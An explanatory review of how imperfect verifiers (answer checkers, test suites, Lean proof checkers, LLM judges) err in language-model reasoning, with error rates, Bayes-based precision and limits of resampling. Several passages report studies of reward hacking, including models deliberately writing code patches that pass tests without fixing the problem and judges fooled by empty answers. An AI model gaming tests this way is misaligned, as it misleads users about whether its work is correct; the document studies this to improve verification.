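# Imperfect verifiers in language-model reasoning, and how model confidence can complement them

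## What verifiers and confidence scores do in a reasoning system

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. On hard questions, current models usually write out their working before answering, and the full text of that working is called a reasoning trace. Because the draws are random, the same model can write different traces for the same problem and reach different answers.

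Many systems therefore check an answer before returning it. The generator is the language model that produces candidate answers. A verifier, or checker, is any component outside the answer itself that accepts, rejects or scores it. A system can also read the generator's confidence, a number that should be high when the generator is likely to be right. The verifier's output and the generator's confidence are both estimates of correctness, and both are often wrong.

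### One problem through the pipeline

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation √(y − 1) = 4 as an example problem. A correct trace squares both sides to get y − 1 = 16, then adds 1 to get y = 17. Suppose the generator samples five traces. Three end with 17, one doubles the 4 instead of squaring it and ends with 9, and one subtracts the 1 instead of adding it and ends with 15.

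The verifier scores the five traces, and the system's design determines how it uses those scores. Under best-of-N, the system returns the answer with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early example in which GPT-3 models sampled many solutions to school arithmetic problems and the system returned the solution that a trained verifier scored highest. Under rejection sampling, the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used a version with a limit of ten attempts, in which the system kept the last one if the verifier had rejected them all. A more cautious system would abstain, returning no answer. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs no verifier and would return 17, which has three of the five votes.

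The verifier itself can take several forms:

- An answer checker extracts the final answer from the trace and compares it with a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra.
- A test suite runs a generated program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
- A proof checker, such as the one in the Lean language, mechanically tests whether a formal proof establishes its stated theorem.
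- A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a trace.
- An LLM judge is a language model, prompted or trained, that reads the problem and the answer and gives a verdict.

An answer checker needs a known correct answer to compare against, so it is used mainly in training and benchmark scoring. On a new problem, the system has to rely on something that works without an answer key, often a process reward model (PRM) or a language model acting as a judge.

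Checking steps and checking answers can also disagree. A trace with two mistakes that cancel out can still end with the correct answer, 17. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the designer has to choose whether to count such a trace as correct. The definitions below count only the final answer, but training on step-level labels can still produce a better verifier. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step-level labels picked the best of 500 solutions more accurately than models trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data.

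Confidence comes from four main sources, which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, list:

- Token probabilities show how strongly the generator favoured a few likely tokens as it wrote (the exact formula comes later).
- Verbalised confidence is a probability of being right that the model states, such as "90%".
- Agreement between samples is the share of traces that reach the most common answer, here three out of five, or 0.6.
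- A probe is a small model that predicts correctness from the generator's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs.

### What acceptance is worth

The false positive rate, ρ+, is the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate, ρ−, is the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. Users most want to know how often an accepted answer is correct. This is the verifier's precision, and it depends on the generator as well as these two rates.

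Suppose ρ+ and ρ− are both 0.1, and the generator is right 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and the verifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 270 out of 340, or 79%. On harder problems, the generator might be right only 5% of the time. With the same error rates, the verifier then accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 32%.

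This is Bayes' rule. If a is the generator's accuracy, then

precision = a(1 − ρ−) / (a(1 − ρ−) + (1 − a)ρ+)

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − ρ−)/ρ+, which is 9 in this example. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become only 9 to 19.

False positives matter more than false negatives here. At 5% accuracy, removing every false negative would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, whereas cutting the false positive rate ρ+ from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise it to 83%. False negatives mostly increase the number of samples needed. Balcan and colleagues make a similar argument about single steps: a system that accepts a wrong step may build on it, but one that rejects a correct step can often rerun the generator, provided it has the compute to do so.

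More retries cannot raise accuracy above this limit. Lu and colleagues note that if the generator has some chance of being right and can resample forever, the accuracy of the accepted answer converges to the verifier's precision. They call the difference between this precision and the generator's own accuracy the verifier gain, which is 49 percentage points in the 30% case and 27 in the 5% case.

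The limit applies to each problem separately, so averages need some care. If a sampled answer has a 30% chance of being correct on half the problems and a 5% chance on the other half, resampling until acceptance gives 56% accuracy overall. Precision over a pooled batch of answers would be 66%, because the easier problems contribute more of the accepted answers.

The example also assumes fixed error rates, but in practice they vary. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as both generators and judges. The judges recognised a smaller share of the correct answers on harder problems and missed a larger share of stronger generators' mistakes. A ρ+ measured on one generator's answers may therefore be too low for a better generator.

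### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. One is calibration, which means that answers with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

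Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the score is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that reports 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one ranks all the right answers above the wrong ones but is badly calibrated.

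*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe on the activations of EF-8B, a forecasting model, with the probabilities the model states. The two ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093, because the stated probabilities were too high in the upper half of the scale.

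A system only needs to rank the five traces to choose among them. But to decide whether an answer is safe to return, or whether to pay for a more expensive check, it needs a score close to the actual frequency with which such answers are correct.

A confidence score also has to rank the right things, which may be problems or answers. Finlay and colleagues distinguish confidence before thinking, which estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, from confidence after answering, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. Confidence before thinking can separate easy problems from hard ones and so have a high AUROC across a benchmark, but it can't help choose between 17 and 15, since both are answers to the same problem.

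A high AUROC does not guarantee high precision either. If accepting an answer counts as a score of 1 and rejecting it as 0, the verifier in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.9 at any level of difficulty, yet two thirds of the answers it accepts on the harder problems are wrong.

### Why builders turned to external checks

The easiest verifier to obtain is the generator itself, checking its own work. An early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

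In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) examined the parts of the self-verification process separately. They tested one model, GPT-4-0613, on 100 instances of each of four puzzles. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised wording.

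In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query and, if it found an error, tried again with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, the judge was a sound verifier, a conventional program that checks these puzzles exactly. The table gives the percentage of instances solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, pass/fail feedback | Sound verifier, first error reported | Sound verifier, 15 fresh samples | Majority vote of 15 |
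|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three puzzles and raised it on Blocksworld. The sound verifier helped on all four, and most of its benefit remained when GPT-4 got no feedback and just answered the original question again until a solution passed. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly matters. Their conclusion fits three of the puzzles but is less consistent with Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

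GPT-4's errors as a judge explain much of the damage. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded correct solutions and used up its rounds on later, worse ones. False negatives do little harm only while the system can keep sampling answers of the same quality.

On Game of 24, 87% of the judge's verdicts were correct, with a ρ+ of 10.4% and a ρ− of 20.7%. But GPT-4 solved only 5% of these puzzles in one attempt. If the same rates applied to its own attempts, Bayes' rule would put the judge's precision at about 29%. This estimate is rough because the rates come from 4,100 test expressions, most of them specially constructed. The loop did much worse than the estimate, and Stechly and colleagues also blame misleading criticisms, which could steer later attempts away from the right answer.

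A further experiment suggests that the quality of the check mattered more than its source. When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging, its ρ+ on Game of 24 fell to 0.2% and its ρ− to 4.3%. The self-critique loop then solved 32% of the puzzles, up from 3% and close to the 38% solved with the sound verifier, but GPT-4 wrote 17 times as many tokens when judging. The same change did little for the other three kinds of puzzle.

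The case for external checks was therefore strong for GPT-4-0613 on puzzles that have an exact checker. But most problems have no such checker, and the model dates from 2023. As later sections discuss, many newer reasoning models already check their work while solving, and Lu and colleagues find little extra gain from asking them to judge it again.

### Two noisy signals

A system thus has two imperfect sources of evidence about an answer, a verifier and the model's own confidence. When does using both work better than using either one alone?

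How much a confidence score adds to a verifier depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. On the harder problems above, accepted answers are right 32% of the time. Adding a confidence threshold that passes 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises precision to 53% if the two signals err independently. On the 30% problems, it raises precision from 79% to 90%. If the wrong answers the verifier accepts are also the ones with the highest confidence scores, the threshold adds little or nothing and still discards 30% of the right answers.

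There is some evidence that different signals can complement each other. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single sample had an average AUROC of 0.71. Averaging stated confidence with agreement between samples raised this to 0.84 with two samples, higher than either signal alone reached with eight. Both signals come from the generator, so a mistake that it makes consistently and confidently will pass both. An external verifier may catch that mistake if it does not tend to make the same errors as the generator.

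## How often checkers are wrong, by type of checker

An external verifier is most useful when it is rarely wrong, or at least errs in a direction the system can tolerate. How often it errs, and in which direction, depends on the type of checker. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that programs that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, while test suites and language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Each pattern has exceptions, and the published figures measure different things. Some are error rates, ρ+ or ρ−, which are the only figures that can be used directly in Bayes' rule. Others give the share of accepted answers that were wrong, or the share of tasks for which somebody found a wrong answer that passes.

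### Answer checkers

An answer checker first extracts the final answer from the trace, usually by looking for an agreed marker such as a box. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that should not matter, such as extra spaces or commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer.

The checker can reject a correct answer at any stage. The generator may write the answer outside the box, end it with a full stop that normalisation leaves in place, or give 12/36 where the reference has 1/3. A wrong answer passes only if it looks equal to the right one, and this happens much less often.

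Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these failures without labelling any answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or changing a fraction's notation, so any rejection of a rewrite is a false negative. A text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. A cascade that tries text, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. The Hugging Face library Math-Verify accepted 79.9% in its default LaTeX mode and only 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. Xin scored each configuration only on rewrites within its stated scope, so the four test sets differ somewhat. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. On the rest, acceptance rates covered a narrower range, from 57.5% to 88.3%.

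Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX mode and 74.1% in its plain mode, so better text cleaning would remove most of them. The cascade was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A system that treats a missing verdict as a rejection will count these as wrong answers.

The cascade also produced a predictable false positive, which is rare. It accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. When Xin changed reference answers by one, the cascade rejected every altered answer if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one if the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected all the altered answers.

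Xin's figures do not estimate ρ− in practice, because models do not produce these rewrites at equal rates. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on answers that models had written to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, a ρ− of about 14%. On the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset ρ− rose to 22%, and on general science questions it exceeded 40%. ρ− was also higher for stronger generators, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

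*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. This figure is a share of rejections, so it depends on the generator's accuracy as well as the checker's. If a generator is right 80% of the time and the checker has no false positives, a ρ− of about 16% is enough to make 38.5% of the rejections wrong. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

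The reference answer can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study which found that 16.4% of a set of model answers marked wrong were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed. The same study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. A checker with a wrong reference rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the mistake, however well it normalises them.

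### Test suites

A program that fails only on untested inputs still passes, so thin test suites mostly produce false positives.

Code benchmarks can have too few tests to catch wrong programs. HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, originally had an average of 10 and 3 tests per problem, and their extended versions have 784 and 105, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced the extended HumanEval, using a language model and alterations of existing inputs to generate new ones, and found many wrong programs that had passed the original tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the extra tests lowered pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples passes, by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

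Longer test suites make mistakes too, sometimes rejecting correct programs. According to the survey, the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that the extended tests reject. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined every such program that had earned a reward during one model family's training and found that only about half were wrong. Counting all the disagreements as false positives would therefore overstate the original tests' error rate by about a factor of two.

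Larger programming tasks leave more room for untested behaviour. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model reads a problem report and writes a patch (a change to the project's code), which hidden tests then check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then checked whether each passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix when run. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8% on average over three runs. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen part of the reference fix, its rate fell to 32.0%.

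These figures are the share of tasks whose tests have a gap that a model can find when it tries, not the rate at which ordinary wrong patches pass. A patch can also differ from the reference fix without being wrong. Under a stricter rule, which counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently from the reference fix on an input that the problem report mentions, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the tasks the only passing "wrong" patches were the correct fix.

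*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often passing patches are wrong when nobody was trying to cheat. It audited 4,487 passing patches from recent Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro models. For each patch, an auditing agent listed the task's requirements, looked for ones the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed. A second agent then checked that the task asked for the tested behaviour. Overall, 34.4% of the patches failed at least one valid new test. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark with new tests written specifically to avoid this problem.

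Rajan's audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong, or 0.9%, far below the other audit's 43.5%. The two audits covered different models and patches, but the standard of proof probably explains much of the gap. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement that the task states. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12, called 20 harmless and was unsure about 15. Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound, and the 43.5% could be too high because it relies on a model's judgement of what each task requires. People did not label the disputed patches in Rajan's audit, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

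Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The rate for the whole benchmark is lower because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, but the flawed tasks still make up about 16% of all 500, before counting any flaws in the rest.

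Model-written tests err even more strongly towards rejection. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to catch known wrong patches, Rajan found that 61.9% of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result failed on the reference fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. If a reference fix is available, running each new test on it removes these errors, but the surviving tests may still miss the fault they were supposed to catch. On SWEPatchTest, a benchmark Rajan cites, only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

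### Proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean use a small core program, the kernel, to confirm that every step of a formal proof follows logically. The weak point is the translation of the original problem into a formal theorem, because the kernel cannot check whether the two match.

For the equation from the previous section, √(y − 1) = 4, a faithful formal statement would be that a real number y satisfies the equation if and only if y = 17. The statement that 17 satisfies it is also true, but leaves open whether there are other solutions. A worse translation might add the condition y < 1 by mistake. No number below 1 satisfies the equation, so the statement "if y < 1 and √(y − 1) = 4, then y = 15" has no counterexamples and is therefore true. The kernel would accept a proof of it.

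Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that a language model often writes the formal statement as well. The method Safe, for example, translates each step of a model's reasoning into a Lean statement and looks for a proof. Lean's kernel checks each proof, but not whether the statements match the meaning of the original steps or together cover every case.

Error rates for this kind of failure are scarce. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, of which automated checks proved 398, but these counts don't give an error rate. Some of the faults, such as statements that are true only because their conditions are impossible, let a system score points without solving the intended problem. Others prevent it from scoring, because no correct solution can prove a false statement. The survey also gives one figure for a complete pipeline,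 which translated answers into formal statements and then proved them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six or seven accepted answers was wrong even though each had a formal proof.

### Language-model judges and trained scorers

An LLM judge with a reference answer can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, which a rule-based checker may miss. However, this flexibility usually leads to more false positives.

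Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a rule-based checker and an LLM verifier on the same benchmark, MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers (ρ−) and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (ρ+). When the LLM verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right increase by a factor of only about 2.5. If the generator is right 30% of the time, this verifier's precision would be 52%, compared with 79% for the verifier in the earlier example, which had error rates of 10%.

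Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that several studies have found this tendency to accept, which is especially common when a model judges its own work or that of a related model. In their own examples, Qwen3-8B checked mathematical solutions step by step. When it accepted a wrong step, its written check often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it rejected a correct step, it tended to treat a minor point of style as a mistake. The researchers could make the judge stricter or more lenient by adjusting its internal activations, but a uniform adjustment made it better at detecting errors and worse at recognizing correct solutions, or the reverse.

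A model's approval of its own answers is especially weak evidence that they are right. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), models of 4 to 12 billion parameters checked their own solutions, and their approval less than doubled the odds that a solution was right. For a model that is right 30% of the time, approval would raise the chance of a correct answer to 46% at most. A separate checker with 116.8 billion parameters was useful for choosing among the same models' answers. This checker differed from the smaller models in family and reasoning training as well as size, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

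Other judges err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues gave small judges the reference answer and asked them about answers that Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, had not accepted. These answers were harder to compare with the reference than usual. Six general-purpose models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters recognised only 49% to 59% of the correct ones on average. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, the published precision and recall imply a ρ+ of only about 2% to 4%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task recognised 86% of the correct answers, with a precision of 90%.

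Trained scoring models can also be too strict. The survey reports that AceMath-7B-RM had a ρ+ of 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers in a test whose wrong answers were artificially corrupted solutions. The scores of process reward models also partly reflect style. In one experiment the survey describes, training a generator to maximize such a model's score raised the score, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased the generator's answers.

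How often an LLM checker is wrong depends as much on the question as on the model. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared two LLM verifiers with a conventional program on 744 checks of simulated telephone conversations. The checks covered simple, observable facts, such as whether an agent had called a required tool or stated a certain figure. Each LLM agreed with the program on about 99% of them, though the program was only a point of comparison. In Rajan's audit, by contrast, an LLM judge had to predict whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Of the 61 approvals that Rajan could settle by running the code, 31 were right. In one set of runs, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight faulty tasks were now fixed, but execution confirmed only one.

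Some judges even approve answers with no content. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with several kinds of deliberately useless answers. The table shows how often selected judges accepted answers that were effectively empty.

| Judge | Effectively empty answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% |
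| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% |

Larger models generally did better, but specialising in mathematics made a judge more vulnerable at every size. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this leaves less for a misleading answer to influence. A judge's vulnerability also depends heavily on which useless answers it receives. In another study that the survey cites, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Models seldom write such answers in ordinary use, so these rates are a poor guide to how often judges err there. The rates matter when a system uses the judge's approval to select answers or train a model, because the system may then come to favour these useless answers.

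Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges had the same correlation r between their errors, the standard formula for the effective number of n votes would be n / (1 + (n − 1)r), and nine votes would be equivalent to two at a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges would be wrong only about 2% of the time, but two independent judges with a coin toss to settle ties would still be wrong 20% of the time. Better ways of combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

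### What determines the direction

A checker's type only roughly predicts its errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends more on what it tests and who built it. Fixed rules that compare an answer with a reference usually err by rejecting correct answers. But the survey also describes a logic benchmark whose rule-based checker tested only the predicted labels, although the task was to find the rule behind them. On up to 74% of the hard problems, one model passed without finding the rule. Similarly, tests that cover too little accept wrong programs, tests that demand one particular implementation reject correct ones, and model-written tests often reject correct programs because the tests contain mistakes.

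| Checker | Usual direction of error | Measured rate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | Rejects correct answers | ρ− of about 14% on mathematics and over 40% on general science (Huang and colleagues) | Differences in wording, formatting and notation |
| Tests with limited coverage | Accept wrong programs | On DeepSWE, 43.5% of passing patches wrong (Yao and colleagues), or at least 0.9% under a stricter rule (Rajan) | Requirements that no test covers |
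| Tests that are too specific or too broad | Reject correct programs | 54.3% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks affected (OpenAI) | Tests that demand unstated details or features |
| Model-written tests | Reject correct programs | 61.9% of 105 tests failed on the reference fix (Rajan) | Mistakes in the tests |
| Proof checker with a translated statement | Accepts proofs of the wrong statement | 15.5% of accepted answers wrong in one pipeline (Gupta and Joshi) | Formal statement differs from the intended problem |
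| LLM judge, ordinary answers | Usually accepts wrong answers | ρ+ of 33.6% and ρ− of 16.2% on MATH-500 (Gupta and Joshi) | Repeats faulty steps without recalculating them |
| Small LLM judge with a reference, hard-to-compare answers | Rejects correct answers | ρ− of 41% to 51% for six general-purpose models (Huang and colleagues) | Equivalence takes several steps to establish |
| LLM judge, effectively empty answers | Accepts wrong answers | 0.2% to 44.4%, depending on the judge (Huang and colleagues) | Responds to surface features of the text |

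## Limits of sampling and search with a faulty verifier

The error rates in the previous section are for single verdicts. A system that samples many answers to one problem, or searches through many partial ones, collects many verdicts and acts on the favourable ones. Each verdict is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer, so beyond some point extra computation stops helping and can make results worse.

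### The ceiling on resampling

Take a single problem that the generator solves with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability p(1 − ρ−) and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)ρ+. Otherwise it rejects the attempt and the system tries again. The total probability of acceptance on each attempt is

s = p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+

To return a right answer on attempt k, the system needs k − 1 rejections followed by the acceptance of a right answer, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × p(1 − ρ−). Summing this over N attempts gives

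P(right answer within N attempts) = [p(1 − ρ−) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and a more general one for several generators. The right-hand factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one sample, which approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor is the verifier's precision on this problem, derived earlier from Bayes' rule. It does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot raise the probability of success above it.

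In the earlier example of a generator that is right 5% of the time and a verifier with error rates of 10%, the system returns a right answer with probability 4.5% after one attempt, 17% after five, 25% after ten and 31% after twenty. This probability cannot exceed 32%, so another thousand attempts would add about one percentage point.

The ceiling has little effect at small sampling budgets. Iyengar shows that with N samples, false positives reduce accuracy by at most N × ρ+, compared with a verifier that has the same ρ− and never accepts a wrong answer. If ρ+ is 1%, for example, false positives reduce accuracy by at most five percentage points with five samples.

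False negatives matter most when the system has few attempts. In Iyengar's data from SWE-bench Verified, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent solved 32.5% of the tasks with one attempt each. When a language model discarded any patch that it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt.

The ceiling also explains why reported results from sampling differ so much. Many reports give coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem, while the accuracy of majority voting over the same samples stayed near 43%. Only a perfect verifier could pick out a correct sample for every problem that has one.

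### Weak generators and thin tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a cheap model could match an expensive one by sampling until its code passed the tests. It used the short programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether a program was correct. Models ranging from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. The researchers excluded problems on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the verifier had no false negatives.

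Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For many of these models, accuracy among passing programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match that accuracy. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, the original tests had a precision below 90%. For example, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

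These models are now old, and the ceilings measured on them do not apply to current ones. But for current models too, a weak model with a verifier cannot match a strong model if the weak model's answers that pass the verifier are correct less often than the strong model's unchecked answers.

Iyengar's analysis of the same HumanEval programs is compatible with this result, although it found that the tests' ρ+ was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. ρ+ is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time with a ρ+ of 31%, and a weak one is right 10% of the time with a ρ+ of 1.5%. About 3% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong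 programs in the first place.

### Why extra attempts can lower the reward

A wrong answer is often worse than no answer, as when a program passes its tests and goes into use with a hidden fault. The discussion so far has treated the two as equally bad. Under that assumption, more attempts never hurt, because they can only raise the probability of returning a right answer towards its ceiling.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and no answer scores 0. Half the problems are easy and half are hard. In each attempt, the generator has a 50% chance of solving an easy problem and a 2% chance of solving a hard one. The verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the results per 100 problems if the system samples until the verifier accepts an answer, up to a maximum number of attempts.

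| Maximum attempts | Right | Wrong | No answer | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 70.3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 13.0 | 36.2 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 58.6 | 29.4 | 12.0 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 62.1 | 37.9 | 0 | 0.24 |

The mean reward peaks at five attempts and then falls towards 0.24 because of the hard problems. By the fifth attempt, the system has returned an answer to nearly 98% of the easy problems, so almost all the unanswered ones are hard. On hard problems, only 29% of accepted answers are right. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 12% on the first attempt to 48% on the fifth and 57% on the sixth, so the sixth attempt loses more reward than it gains.

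Each attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success as the last, so repetition itself does not make the answers worse. What changes is the mix of problems that remain. If the system knew p for each problem, the best policy would be simple. Where a wrong answer costs c points, trying pays only if

p(1 − ρ−) > c(1 − p)ρ+

If this condition holds and attempts carry no penalty, the system should keep sampling until an answer passes, but if the condition fails, it should not attempt the problem. In the example, the break-even value of p is 4.8%, and it would rise to 16.7% if a wrong answer lost 4 points. A system that could recognise the hard problems and skip them would earn 0.45 per problem, compared with 0.38 for the best fixed limit. This is one reason to estimate difficulty before sampling.

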